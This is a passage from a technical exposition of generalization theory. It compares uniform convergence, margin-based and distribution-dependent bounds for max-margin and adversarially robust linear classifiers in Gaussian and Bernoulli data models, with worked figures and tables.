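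Nagarajan and Kolter make the signal weaker as n grows, so for every n the signal contributes 4 to a training example's score and the example's own memorized noise contributes about 32. On a fresh example, the score is 4 ± 32√(n/D), which gives a standard (non-adversarial) classification error of about 0.004% when D = 1,000n. The margin expression, by contrast, is about 0.89 for every n. In the Gaussian model, the same eight-to-one ratio of noise to signal occurs at n = σ²/8.

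They define the tightest possible uniform convergence bound by discarding a collection of training sets with total probability at most p and keeping only the classifiers that the algorithm learns from the remaining sets. Any smaller class of classifiers would leave out some that the algorithm returns. The bound is the largest difference between a remaining classifier's population error and its error on a remaining training set, over all pairs of the two.

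The proof pairs each training set S with a second set S′ that has the same labels and signals but with every noise vector negated.

1. The classifier learned from S gives each example in S′ a score of about 4 − 32 = −28, so it gets all of S′ wrong.
2. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ has the same distribution as an ordinary training set. Discarding sets of total probability p therefore cannot remove S′ for most choices of S.
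3. For p up to 1/4, some S exists for which both S and S′ remain, the learned classifier has a standard error of at most η, and it misclassifies all of S′. The difference between its two errors is then at least 1 − η.

The theorem holds if D is at least a constant times both n ln(n/p) and n ln(1/η). It covers the ramp loss as well as the mistake count. For the same reason, bounds that depend on the individual classifier, for example through the length of its weight vector, fail for most training sets.

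The noise in S′ lines up against the weights, which independent noise almost never does. The same construction works in the Gaussian model whenever n is clearly below σ². With d = 100 million, σ = 50 and n = 100, the averaging classifier scores about −47,000 on the reversed examples and 1,960 on fresh ones. At n = 200, the classifier also has negligible robust error for ε = 1/4, yet a two-sided uniform convergence bound is still nearly vacuous. The failure of such a bound therefore does not show that a classifier lacks robustness.

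Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar effect in a neural network trained to separate two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label, the network misclassified every altered point, even though its error on fresh points was falling as the training set grew. The effect depends on the data. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified both the fresh points and the altered set correctly.

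### The dispute over one-sided bounds

A guarantee of low error needs only a one-sided bound, which limits how far the population error can exceed the training error. The reversed data set S′ shows the opposite difference, since the classifier fails on it but does well on the population. Nagarajan and Kolter concede that their theorem therefore does not apply to one-sided bounds.

In their example, a one-sided bound for the smallest class would be tiny, because nearly every classifier in it has a standard error of at most η. But using this bound would be circular, because one would have to know the errors to choose the class. They also argue that all existing techniques produce two-sided bounds. This includes PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern classifiers drawn at random from a distribution, even though these usually appear in one-sided form. They prove that two-sided convergence still limits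 the results of the two standard ways of turning PAC-Bayes bounds into bounds for a single classifier. In the linear example, one of the two resulting bounds cannot fall below about 22%.

*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to one-sided bounds by also assuming that the bound must hold for more than one distribution. Two distributions with opposite class centres, θ and −θ, are enough. If we reverse the signal in every example of a training set from the first distribution, keeping the noise and the labels, we get a typical sample from the second. The class of classifiers must therefore include the one learned from this new set. That classifier is wrong on almost all of the first distribution, but it gets the whole original training set right because it has memorized the noise the two sets share. Its population error exceeds its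 training error by nearly 1, and a one-sided bound must allow for that gap.

Glasgow and colleagues argue that it is fair to require a bound to cover both distributions, because whoever designs the bound does not usually know the true distribution in advance. Margin bounds meet this requirement automatically, since ρ and γ are the same for θ and −θ. A bound for a single known θ could avoid the problem, but if θ were known, there would be nothing left to learn.

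### A large margin is not enough, but a nearly maximal one is

Glasgow and colleagues use a linear model with a signal of fixed length and noise that is perpendicular to it. Their results depend on the ratio of the squared signal length to the squared noise length, multiplied by n. In the notation of the Gaussian model, this quantity is

κ = n/σ² = n/(c²√d).

"Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails" proves that κ has two thresholds when d is large enough relative to n. Above the first, every classifier with a nearly maximal margin has low error, provided the noise along any single direction is small compared with the signal. Below the second, uniform convergence bounds are nearly vacuous. For the linear model the thresholds are κ = 0 and κ = 1. At sample sizes between them, which extend up to σ², the max-margin classifier works but uniform convergence can't prove it.

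Two weight vectors of length 1 illustrate why. One points along θ and classifies everything correctly. The other is the normalized sum of the signed noise vectors, which fits the training set but has 50% error on fresh data. If the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, the training margins of these two vectors are √d and √(d/κ). The second margin is much larger when κ is small, but mixing the two vectors gives a larger margin than either alone, and the best mixture weights them in the ratio √κ to 1. Its squared alignment with θ is κ/(1 + κ) = n/(n + σ²), the same as the averaging classifier's.

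This calculation also shows how large a margin a bad classifier can have. If we reverse the θ part of the best mixture, we get a classifier that misclassifies nearly all fresh examples but still fits the training set when κ is below 1. Its margin is (1 − κ)/(1 + κ) of the maximum. At κ = 1/3, it has half the maximum margin and an error of nearly 100%.

A margin bound of the form G/γ² must be at least about 1 for the reversed classifier. The max-margin classifier's margin is only moderately larger, so its bound cannot be much smaller. The last column below gives the smallest value the bound can take for the max-margin classifier, with σ = 50.

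| Examples n | κ | Share of maximum margin, noise only | Share of maximum margin, θ part reversed | Lowest possible bound for the max-margin classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 98% | 92% | 85% |
| 833 | 1/3 | 87% | 50% | 25% |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 75% | 11% | 1% |

These figures come from the simplified calculation with perpendicular noise. The theorem itself covers every bound that falls as a fixed power of the margin. When κ is below 1, any such bound is at least a positive constant for the max-margin classifier, with probability close to 1/2 over the training set.

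For classifiers with a nearly maximal margin, Glasgow and colleagues prove a different kind of bound. In the notation of the Gaussian model, it limits the standard error to about

e^(−n/(36c⁴)) + e^(−n/8).

The expression no longer depends on the dimension. For c = 0.5 it is below 1% from 37 examples on, provided that n also exceeds an unspecified constant. Wang and Thrampoulidis had already obtained a comparable guarantee for the max-margin classifier when d is larger than about n ln n. The newer theorem requires d to be only a constant multiple of n when κ is fixed, and it also covers classifiers that fall slightly short of the maximum margin. The permitted shortfall is a fraction of order κ when κ is small. Such a limit makes sense because, with ten examples in the table, a classifier that consists only of noise is within 0.2% of the maximum.

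In the linear model, an assumption about how the algorithm builds its weights can replace the assumption of a near-maximal margin. Gradient descent from zero produces a weighted sum of the training inputs. It cannot fit an example's noise without also adding that example's share of θ, so it cannot produce the noise-only vector or the reversed one. Glasgow and colleagues show that for such weighted sums, a large average score on the training set guarantees a component along θ. Their printed error bound omits a factor of order κ² from the exponent. The proof needs this factor when κ is small, because without it the bound would be far below the averaging classifier's true error.

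They also find a gap between the thresholds for a two-layer neural network. The data form four clusters, at ±μ₁ with label +1 and at ±μ₂ with label −1, so no linear classifier can separate them. Each hidden unit outputs the positive part of its input raised to the power h. For h = 1.5, uniform convergence fails below κ = 4, but networks with a nearly maximal margin are guaranteed to work above κ ≈ 1.04. Below κ ≈ 1.04, some of them do no better than guessing. For h = 1, the common ReLU unit, the two thresholds coincide.

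### Uniform convergence for a simpler classifier

These failures all concern classes that contain the learned classifier itself. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, propose applying uniform convergence to a surrogate instead, a related classifier that depends less on the details of the training set. The gap between the learned classifier's population and training errors is then the sum of three differences:

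- the learned classifier's population error minus the surrogate's,
- the surrogate's population error minus its training error,
- the surrogate's training error minus the learned classifier's.

Only the second difference needs uniform convergence. A good surrogate may make more training mistakes than the original, as long as its training error reliably indicates its population error.

A classifier for strings of bits illustrates this. It is correct on every input except those formed by flipping every bit of a training input. Such inputs are extremely rare, so its error is tiny, but flipping the whole training set produces a data set on which it is almost always completely wrong. The surrogate averages over the results of redrawing the first k bits of each training input at random. The average population error stays the same, and the surrogate rarely errs on the flipped set, because the redrawn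 bits seldom match the original ones. With 1,000 training strings of 100 bits, redrawing 30 bits gives a bound of about 0.0013% on the expected gap.

In the linear example of Nagarajan and Kolter, an obvious surrogate keeps the signal weights and sets the noise weights to zero. They noted that this surrogate has a good uniform convergence bound, but objected that the bound does not explain why the original classifier works. The decomposition by Negrea and colleagues shows that the missing step is a proof that restoring the noise weights hardly changes the population error. That proof depends on fresh noise being independent of the weights and adding only about σ to the score.

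One can also redraw all the noise in the training set and average over it. The surrogate in this example is then the same for every training set, so uniform convergence holds trivially. But Negrea and colleagues point out that the decomposition becomes a tautology when the surrogate doesn't depend on the data. The surrogate's training error is then equal, on average, to the population error one wanted to bound, so one still has to calculate that error from the distribution.

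The two positions are therefore compatible. Uniform convergence can explain part of a classifier's performance once another argument has dealt with the memorized noise. In the Gaussian model, that other argument accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the number of examples needed. In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) suggests either modifying uniform convergence or building more information about the distribution into the bounds, for example through unlabelled data.

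## Bounds that use more of the distribution

Bounds that account for how the data spread over different directions can be much smaller than margin bounds, which do not use this information. In the Gaussian model, however, the best-known bound of this kind still requires on the order of √d examples.

### The margin-adapted dimension

Sabato, Srebro and Tishby (2010), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Large-Margin Learning*, start from the second-moment matrix E[xxᵀ]. Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d are the average squared lengths of the data along d perpendicular directions. The margin-adapted dimension k_γ is the smallest k for which

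λ_{k+1} + … + λ_d ≤ γ²k.

The k directions with the largest eigenvalues count as dimensions, and only the data's length matters in the remaining directions. Suppose γ = 1 and x has 1,001 independent coordinates with mean zero, the first with variance 1,000 and the others with variance 0.001 each. The dimension and the average squared length are both 1,001, so neither a VC bound nor a margin bound is small. But k_γ is 1, because the last 1,000 variances add up to 1.

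The guarantee applies to margin-error minimization, meaning any method that chooses, among weight vectors of length at most 1, one that gives the fewest training examples a score of γ or less. For every distribution, on the order of k_γ/η² examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to bring the standard error within η of the lowest possible margin error.

In the Gaussian model, the second-moment matrix is θθᵀ + σ²I. Its eigenvalue along θ is d + σ², and the other d − 1 eigenvalues are σ². The condition becomes (d − k)σ² ≤ γ²k, so k_γ is

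dσ²/(γ² + σ²), rounded up.

At γ = √d/2, a margin that practically every score along θ exceeds, k_γ is about 4σ². For c = 0.5 this equals √d, which is 100 in 10,000 dimensions, 1,000 in a million and 10,000 in 100 million. The squared margin ratios for the same γ are 104, 1,004 and 10,004. The refinement lowers the count by only four examples in each case because the noise is equally strong in every direction, so no small group of directions accounts for most of it.

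### What the matching lower bound covers

Sabato and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order k_γ, which seems to contradict learning from one example. The bound applies when some rotation of x has independent, mean-zero coordinates whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, up to a fixed factor. The Gaussian model meets this condition. The bound holds for every labelling of the inputs, as long as η is below 1/2 minus the lowest margin error.

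The contradiction disappears because their sample complexity is the number of examples at which every margin-error minimizer succeeds, which allows for a learner that breaks ties among minimizers in the worst possible way. In the Gaussian model, the noise-only weight vector has a standard error of 50% and a training margin of about σ√(d/n). This margin exceeds √d/2 until n reaches 4σ², which is k_γ, so a learner that minimizes margin error may return this vector until then. The averaging classifier also gives every training example a score above √d/2, so it is another minimizer, and it works from the first example on.

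The general proof uses the same freedom. If the inputs of 2n examples are nearly perpendicular and long enough, some weight vector of length 1 labels the first n correctly and the last n incorrectly, all with margin γ. The opposite weight vector does the reverse. At least one of the two is wrong on any fresh input, so at least one has a standard error of at least 1/2, even though it labels n of the examples correctly with margin γ.

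Sabato and colleagues make a similar comparison. They consider two Gaussian classes with noise of variance 1 and centres at distance v from the origin, where v⁴ is much smaller than d. Margin-error minimization needs on the order of d/v² examples, while a learner that estimates the class means needs far fewer. For the averaging classifier, the alignment formula gives about d/v⁴. The noise level σ = c·d^(1/4) corresponds to v⁴ = d/c⁴, which is just outside their range, and at that level the averaging classifier needs only a constant number of examples.

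No function of the second-moment matrix can give the right sample size for all distributions. Sabato and colleagues (2012) prove this with two data sets in which the label equals the first coordinate, which is ±1.

- In one, each of the other d − 1 coordinates is ±1/√2 at random.
- In the other, a coin flip decides whether the other coordinates are all ±1 at random or all zero.

The two data sets have identical second-moment matrices, and for γ = 1 both have a margin-adapted dimension of order d. Margin-error minimization needs on the order of d examples for the first data set. For the second, a single example whose coordinates after the first are all zero forces the weight vector to be (1, 0, …, 0), which makes no errors. A sample of seven contains such an example with probability above 99%.

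### Norm bounds with sharp constants

Another way to improve a norm-based bound is to assume Gaussian data and work out the constants exactly. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) does this for linear regression. It uses the Gaussian width of a class of predictors to bound the error of every predictor in the class that fits the training data exactly. The Gaussian width is the average, over a random Gaussian input x, of the largest value of ⟨w,x⟩ among weight vectors w in the class. In some settings, the bound is sharp enough to explain benign overfitting, in which a predictor fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts nearly as well as possible.

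Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, extend the approach to classification. For a loss f that depends on the score s, the Moreau envelope with parameter τ is

f_τ(s) = min over u of f(u) + τ(u − s)²,

which is a smoothed version of f and never larger than f. They assume Gaussian inputs and a label that depends on only a few directions. With high probability, all weight vectors w then satisfy

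population average of f_τ ≤ training average of f + τC(w)²/n + a correction for the few directions.

Here C(w) bounds how much the remaining directions can contribute to the score of a fresh sample, and the bound must hold for all w at once. By Cauchy-Schwarz, C(w) is about the length of w in those directions times the length of the noise.

For the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s)², the envelope is τ/(1 + τ) times the loss. The max-margin classifier, scaled so that its smallest training score is 1, has zero training loss. Dividing both sides of the bound by τ/(1 + τ) and letting τ go to zero leaves C(w)²/n as the main term of the bound on the population loss.

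The inputs of the Gaussian model form two clouds instead of one. But the signed inputs yx form a single Gaussian cloud around θ, and the theorem allows an offset that absorbs the mean, so one can apply it with θ as the special direction. When n is well below d, the max-margin classifier has the same alignment as the averaging classifier, and the main term works out to

(σ²/(n + σ²))².

The score on a fresh example averages n/(n + σ²), so it falls short of 1 by σ²/(n + σ²). The true squared hinge loss is therefore the same expression, and the main term of the bound is exact.

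It reaches 1% at n = 9σ², compared with about 99σ² for the fast-rate margin expression. Both still grow like √d, and the remaining excess comes from the loss function. With d = 100 million, σ = 50 and n = 100, a fresh example has a score of 0.038 ± 0.001. The label is practically always right, but the squared hinge loss is 0.92 because the score is far below 1.

### Risk bounds for two noisy clouds

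To recover the true sample complexity, a bound must compare the signal in a fresh score with the typical size of the noise in that score. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, prove such a bound for the max-margin classifier. In their model, x = yμ + noise. The noise has covariance matrix Σ, whose eigenvalues are now λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, and after a rotation its coordinates are independent with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Write V = μᵀΣμ. The theorem has two conditions, for some constant C:

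- the sum of the λᵢ is at least C times the largest of n^(3/2)λ₁, n√(Σλᵢ²) and n√(V ln n),
- ‖μ‖₂² ≥ C√V.

With probability at least 1 − 1/n, the standard error is then at most

exp(−C′n‖μ‖₂⁴ / (nV + Σλᵢ² + nλ₁²)).

The first condition makes the noise vectors of different examples nearly perpendicular. All training examples are then support vectors, so the max-margin classifier has an explicit formula, as in the analysis by Wang and Thrampoulidis.

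Dividing the Gaussian model by σ gives μ = θ/σ and Σ = I. The conditions then allow n up to order √d once d is large enough, and apart from the constant C′ the exponent is the one that Wang and Thrampoulidis obtained,

E = (d/σ²) · n/(n + σ²).

For n well below σ², the exponent in the bound by Cao and colleagues is about n/c⁴. They also prove lower bounds with the same exponent, up to constants, for n well below σ² and for n well above it. An earlier bound by Chatterji and Long has the exponent ‖μ‖₂⁴/d, which is 1/c⁴ here and does not improve with more data.

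The difference from a margin bound is clearer when the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. A margin bound compares the sum of the eigenvalues with n‖μ‖₂², while the bound by Cao and colleagues compares the sum of the squared eigenvalues with n‖μ‖₂⁴. If λₖ = k^(−3/4), the first sum rises from 37 to 397 as the dimension grows from 10,000 to 100 million, while the second stays at 2.6. The error also depends on the direction of μ, through V. It is lower when μ lies along a direction with little noise, even if the data norm and the length of μ are unchanged.

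### Heavier tails and wrong labels

Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, show that the noise need not have Gaussian-like tails. Their noise vectors may also differ widely in length, as long as they are nearly perpendicular to each other and to μ. In the simplest case, the noise has independent coordinates with variance 1 and bounded fourth moments. Their conditions then require ‖μ‖₂ and n to exceed certain constants and d to be at least of order n³ and n^(3/2)‖μ‖₂. The standard error is at most a constant times

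1/‖μ‖₂² + d/(n‖μ‖₂⁴).

This expression equals 1/E. Without assumptions about the tails, the proof has to use Markov's inequality, which gives 1/E where Cao and colleagues have an exponential. The bound has what Hashimoto and colleagues call a phase transition at ‖μ‖₂² = d/n, which is also the boundary between Wang and Thrampoulidis's two regimes. More data help when ‖μ‖₂² is below d/n, because the second term dominates, but once ‖μ‖₂² exceeds d/n, the first term dominates and only a stronger signal helps.

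The following table compares the main terms for d = 100 million and σ = 50, with all unspecified constants set to 1.

| Result | Main term | Examples for 1% | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin bound, fast rate | (1 + σ²)/(n + σ²) | 247,600 | data norm and margin |
| Zhou and colleagues | (σ²/(n + σ²))² | 22,500 | Gaussian noise, its covariance, the direction of θ |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | 1/E | 7 | opposite class means, nearly perpendicular noise, its covariance |
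| Cao and colleagues | e^(−E) | 1 | the same, with independent coordinates and light tails |

The last two theorems do not formally cover such small samples. The probability 1 − 1/n is zero when n = 1, and Hashimoto and colleagues' condition requires n to be at least several hundred. For n = 1, we have to rely on the direct calculation for the averaging classifier.

Hashimoto and colleagues also study training sets in which a fraction q of the labels is wrong. In high dimensions, a max-margin classifier fits the wrong labels too. Its error on equally noisy test labels is at least about q. The bound on the excess over q contains a new term of order qn/d, which does not shrink as the signal grows.

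A short calculation shows why. Let a be the amount that the signal contributes to the score of a correctly labelled training example, and scale the weights so that every training score is 1. Memorized noise must supply the remaining 1 − a. For a mislabelled example, the signal contributes −a, so memorized noise must supply 1 + a. When the signal is strong, the shortest weight vector is close to the one that needs the least memorized noise, which has a = 1 − 2q. The squared ratio of noise to signal in a fresh score is then about

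4q(1 − q)/(1 − 2q)² · n/d,

and the length of μ has dropped out. A stronger signal makes the mislabelled examples harder to fit by the same factor by which it makes fresh examples easier to classify.

For Gaussian noise and d much larger than n², Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the excess error vanishes if ‖μ‖₂ is much larger than (d/n)^(1/4) and does not vanish if ‖μ‖₂ is of that order or smaller. In the Gaussian model, ‖μ‖₂ is n^(1/4)/c times this threshold. For a fixed c, the excess error therefore goes to zero if and only if n grows without limit, however slowly. The true standard error behaves the same way when all labels are correct.

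### Exact formulas when n is proportional to d

In *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*, Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2019) derive exact limits, rather than bounds, for the training margin and the standard error as n and d go to infinity at a fixed ratio. The inputs come from a single Gaussian centred at the origin, and the probability of each label depends on ⟨θ,x⟩. The formulas match simulations with only a few hundred examples and dimensions. They remark that classical margin bounds give no insight into the error in the models they examine.

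The proof uses Gordon's comparison inequality, which replaces a problem with d unknown weights by one with a few unknown numbers. For two Gaussian clouds with noise of variance 1, the comparison works as follows. A weight vector of length 1 and alignment a can reach a training margin m if

E[max(0, m − a‖μ‖₂ − Z)²] ≤ (1 − a²) · d/n,

where Z is a standard normal variable. The right-hand side measures how much the weights perpendicular to μ can help by fitting noise. The max-margin classifier has the alignment that allows the largest m, and its standard error is Φ(−a‖μ‖₂). When n is much smaller than d, the left-hand side is close to (m − a‖μ‖₂)². The solution is then the familiar squared alignment n/(n + σ²).

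When n is proportional to d, the error at noise level σ = c·d^(1/4) is practically zero. The formulas are informative when σ is proportional to √d, so the next table uses σ = √d/2, which gives ‖μ‖₂ = 2 and a lowest possible standard error of 2.3%. The figures come from solving the condition above numerically.

| d/n | Max-margin, standard error | Averaging, standard error | (ρ/γ)²/n with the training margin |
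|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 3.7% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 11.3% | 9.1% | 0.69 |
| 20 | 21.3% | 20.7% | 0.88 |

The margin bound is far above the actual error even here, where it has the right growth rate. It also cannot show that averaging beats the max-margin classifier, because the max-margin classifier has a larger training margin by definition.

These formulas require the covariance matrix, the position of θ relative to the matrix's eigenvectors, and the rule that generates the labels. *Universality of max-margin classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) proves that the inputs don't have to be Gaussian. For inputs with independent coordinates, and for the outputs of a one-layer neural network with random weights, the limits depend only on the covariance of the inputs and their covariance with the labels.

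The two data sets in Sabato and colleagues' counterexample agree in both quantities, yet one is far easier to learn because its coordinates are not independent. Most of them are zero at the same time, so a single example can determine the whole weight vector. A crucial step in the universality proof is to show that the number of support vectors grows in proportion to n.

### Adversarially trained classifiers

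Exact formulas also exist for adversarial training, which minimizes the worst-case loss on perturbed training examples. Montanari and colleagues cite work by Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi that characterizes it for random features assuming universality, and later work that proves universality for adversarial training.

In the Gaussian model with n well below d, one can find the adversarially trained counterpart of the max-margin classifier by hand. An l-infinity adversary with budget ε lowers every training score by ε‖w‖₁. The learner therefore looks for the weight vector of length 1 that maximizes

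(smallest training score) − ε‖w‖₁.

As with the ordinary margin, one can replace the smallest training score with the score of a weighted average z of the signed examples. For a given z, the best w points in the direction of z soft-thresholded by ε. The training examples are nearly interchangeable, so z is close to their plain average, and adversarial training amounts to soft-thresholding the averaging classifier's weights by ε.

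The best algorithm for a random Gaussian θ also uses soft-thresholding, but it applies the threshold ε to the posterior mean, which is n/(n + σ²) times the average. This is the same as thresholding the average itself by

ε(1 + σ²/n).

With d = 100 million, σ = 50, ε = 1/4 and n = 100, this threshold is 6.5, which is 26 times the threshold in adversarial training. The coordinates of the average have a standard deviation of about 5.1, most of it due to noise from the training data. The best algorithm sets 80% of the weights to zero, compared with 4% for adversarial training.

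To reach a robust error of 1%, the adversarially trained classifier needs 112 examples, plain averaging needs 117, and the best algorithm needs 37. Adversarial training helps so little because it compares the attack with the training scores, which memorized noise has inflated. A learner who knew σ could correct for this by training against an adversary with budget ε(1 + σ²/n), which gives the best algorithm's weights. The training margin and the data norm do not determine this budget, because with n = 100, a data set with no signal would have nearly the same values of both.

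## Data models where margin and robustness relate differently

The paper by Schmidt and colleagues uses two data models, the Gaussian model and the Bernoulli model. In the Bernoulli model, every coordinate of an input and of the unknown vector θ is +1 or −1. A fair coin flip sets the label y, and each coordinate xᵢ then independently equals yθᵢ with probability 1/2 + τ and −yθᵢ otherwise. A small τ makes the problem hard because each coordinate is then close to a coin flip.

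### The same margin ratio as the Gaussian model

Every input has length exactly √d. The signed example yx has mean 2τθ, so a weight vector of length 1 along θ gives scores that average 2τ√d, with a standard deviation of just under 1. Taking this average as the margin, as in the Gaussian model,

(ρ/γ)² ≈ d/(4τ²d) = 1/(4τ²).

With τ = c·d^(−1/4), this is √d/(4c²), which grows like the ratio in the Gaussian model. The match is exact when σ² = 1/(4τ²) − 1, because dividing all the data by 2τ gives signed examples with mean θ and that variance in each coordinate, as in the Gaussian model. The two models then have the same second-moment matrix, so bounds that use the spread of the data in different directions, such as those based on the margin-adapted dimension, are also the same for both.

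Standard learning is equally easy in both models. The classifier with weights yx, where (x, y) is a single training example, gives a fresh input a score that averages 4τ²d with a standard deviation of about √d. Its standard error is therefore about Φ(−4τ²√d), which is Φ(−4c²) when τ = c·d^(−1/4). For c = 1 this is 0.003%, the same as in the Gaussian model with σ = 0.5·d^(1/4). Theorem 8 of Schmidt and colleagues guarantees an error of at most 1% with high probability when τ ≥ 1.23·d^(−1/4), a condition given in their appendix. Under the normal approximation, τ ≥ 0.76·d^(−1/4) is enough.

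### Linear classifiers under attack

With the weight vector θ, the score averages 2τd, and an l-infinity adversary with budget ε subtracts ε‖θ‖₁ = εd from it. So even a learner who knows θ and uses it as the weight vector misclassifies almost every attacked input once ε is noticeably above 2τ. Schmidt and colleagues prove that for ε above 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, regardless of how much data it was trained on.

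Below this limit, linear classifiers need many examples. With 100 million dimensions, τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.005 (a quarter of a signed coordinate's mean, 2τ), the classifier built from one example has scores of 40,000 ± 10,000, but the adversary can subtract 500,000. The averaging classifier needs roughly 117 examples to reach 1% robust error, as it does in the matching Gaussian model with ε = 1/4.

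Schmidt and colleagues prove in Theorem 9 that no method of choosing linear weights avoids this growth. In the proof, θ is chosen at random from all vectors of +1s and −1s.

1. A training example with +1 in signed coordinate i multiplies the odds that θᵢ = +1 by (1 + 2τ)/(1 − 2τ), and one with −1 divides the odds by the same factor. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds is about 4τ times the surplus of +1s over −1s. As long as n is at most 1/τ², this surplus is typically of order √n. Given the training set, the expected value of θᵢ is therefore only of order τ√n, or τ√(n ln d) if the limit has to hold for all coordinates at once.
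2. Whatever weights w the learner picks, the expected value of ⟨w,θ⟩ is then at most of order τ√(n ln d)·‖w‖₁. A fresh signed example has mean 2τθ, so the expected score is at most of order τ²√(n ln d)·‖w‖₁.
3. The adversary subtracts ε‖w‖₁. If n is well below ε²/(τ⁴ ln d), the expected score is a small fraction of this. To get from the expected score to a probability, the proof splits the score into a nonnegative part with a small mean, which is rarely large, and a symmetric part, which is at most zero at least half of the time. The attack therefore succeeds with probability close to 1/2.

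In full, a linear classifier has an expected robust error of at least 1/2 − α if ε is below 3τ and

n ≤ ε²α² / (5000·τ⁴ ln(4d/α)).

With τ = c·d^(−1/4) and a fixed α, the right-hand side is of order ε²d/ln d, compared with ε²√d/ln d in the Gaussian model. But ε has to shrink with τ, which offsets the larger power of d. At perturbations of order τ, the bound is of order √d/ln d. It only describes the growth rate. For τ = d^(−1/4), ε = τ/2 and α = 1/4, it does not rule out that one example is enough until the dimension exceeds 100 trillion.

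### Thresholding

A classifier can avoid the problem by first applying a map T that rounds each coordinate to +1 if it is at least 0 and to −1 otherwise. If ε is below 1, the adversary cannot change the sign of any coordinate, so T turns every perturbed input back into the original. A linear classifier applied after T therefore has the same robust error as standard error. By Theorem 10 of Schmidt and colleagues, one example is enough for 1% robust error at any ε below 1.

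No classifier can do better than this limit, because at ε = 1 the adversary can move every input of either class to the origin, and any classifier then errs on at least half of the inputs.

| 100 million dimensions | Gaussian, σ = 50 | Bernoulli, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared margin ratio | 2,501 | 2,500 |
| Standard error from one example | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Perturbation size ε | 0.25 | 0.005 |
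| Averaging, examples for 1% robust error | 117 | about 117 |
| Best method, examples for 1% robust error | 37 (random Gaussian θ) | 1 |

The perturbation sizes ε in the table are a quarter of each model's mean signed coordinate. With thresholding, the Bernoulli entry would still be 1 at ε = 0.99, about 50 times the Bernoulli model's mean.

The margin measures distance to a flat boundary, which is the wrong kind of boundary for robustness in the Bernoulli model. At ε = 0.005, the attack reduces the average score along θ from 200 to 150, so a robust margin bound requires 16/9 times as many examples as a standard one. At ε = 0.02, the attack leaves no margin, and the bound gives no guarantee for any number of examples, although one example is enough to learn a robust classifier with a boundary that isn't flat.

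Thresholding doesn't help in the Gaussian model, where the lower bound applies to every algorithm. With σ = 50, about 0.4% of a fresh input's coordinates lie within 0.25 of zero, so the adversary can change their signs. About half of those changes hurt a thresholded classifier trained on one example, lowering its score by about 400,000, while the signal contributes only about 25,000. In the Bernoulli model, no coordinate is close enough to zero for the adversary to change its sign.

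### What thresholding explains

Robustness had been much easier to achieve on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly close to black or white, than on colour photographs. Schmidt and colleagues proposed the Bernoulli model to explain this difference. They also report that a thresholding layer reduces the number of examples a neural network needs to become robust on MNIST.

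One conference reviewer of the paper by Schmidt and colleagues called the thresholding result "a bit trivial", since rounding removes any perturbation too small to change a sign. The authors' response later satisfied the reviewer. The rounding step is trivial, but the theorem is informative because the paper pairs it with a lower bound of order √d/ln d for linear classifiers on the same data.

Another reviewer gave two reasons to doubt that the model explains MNIST. The first was that the model treats pixels as independent within a class, although relations between pixels should matter for robustness. The thresholding step does not require independence. For any distribution on vectors of +1s and −1s, thresholding makes robust learning at ε < 1 exactly as easy as standard learning, even if the coordinates are dependent. Independence matters only for the claim that standard learning takes one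 example.

The second reason was that rounding pixels to a few values had not improved robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, or on the larger photograph collection ImageNet. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) examined this in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, rounding to two values raised the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network under attack from 0% to 75%, and that of an adversarially trained one from 93% to 97%. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had 45.5% accuracy under attack without rounding and at most 47.2% with it. Rounding to only two values per colour channel reduced its accuracy to 34%.

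They attribute the difference to how pixel values cluster. Rounding is safe if the values form a few tight groups that are far apart. CIFAR-10 has no such groups, so coarse rounding destroys information, while fine rounding leaves many pixels close enough to a rounding boundary for a small perturbation to push them across. Coordinates near zero cause the same problem in the Gaussian model. The second doubt therefore supports the contrast between the two models, though it also shows how few data sets resemble the Bernoulli model.

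Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, found that robust error can differ greatly even between two versions of the same images. A training method that certifies an upper limit on robust error reached 3.00% on MNIST images rounded to black and white, and 37.70% on the originals. They argue that the contrast between binary and Gaussian data may not be the essential reason for these differences, since gradual changes to the inputs that preserve their meaning can also have large effects.

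In a blurred Bernoulli model, robust error can rise sharply while the squared margin ratio changes little. For example, let the model have d = 100 million and τ = 0.01, with Gaussian noise added to every coordinate. A thresholded classifier learned from one example faces perturbations of size up to ε = 1/4. When the noise has standard deviation 0.2, the adversary can change few signs, and the robust error is about 0.1%. When it is 0.3, the adversary can lower the score by about 620,000, and the classifier gets almost everything wrong. The squared margin ratio rises only from 2,600 to 2,725 between these two noise levels.

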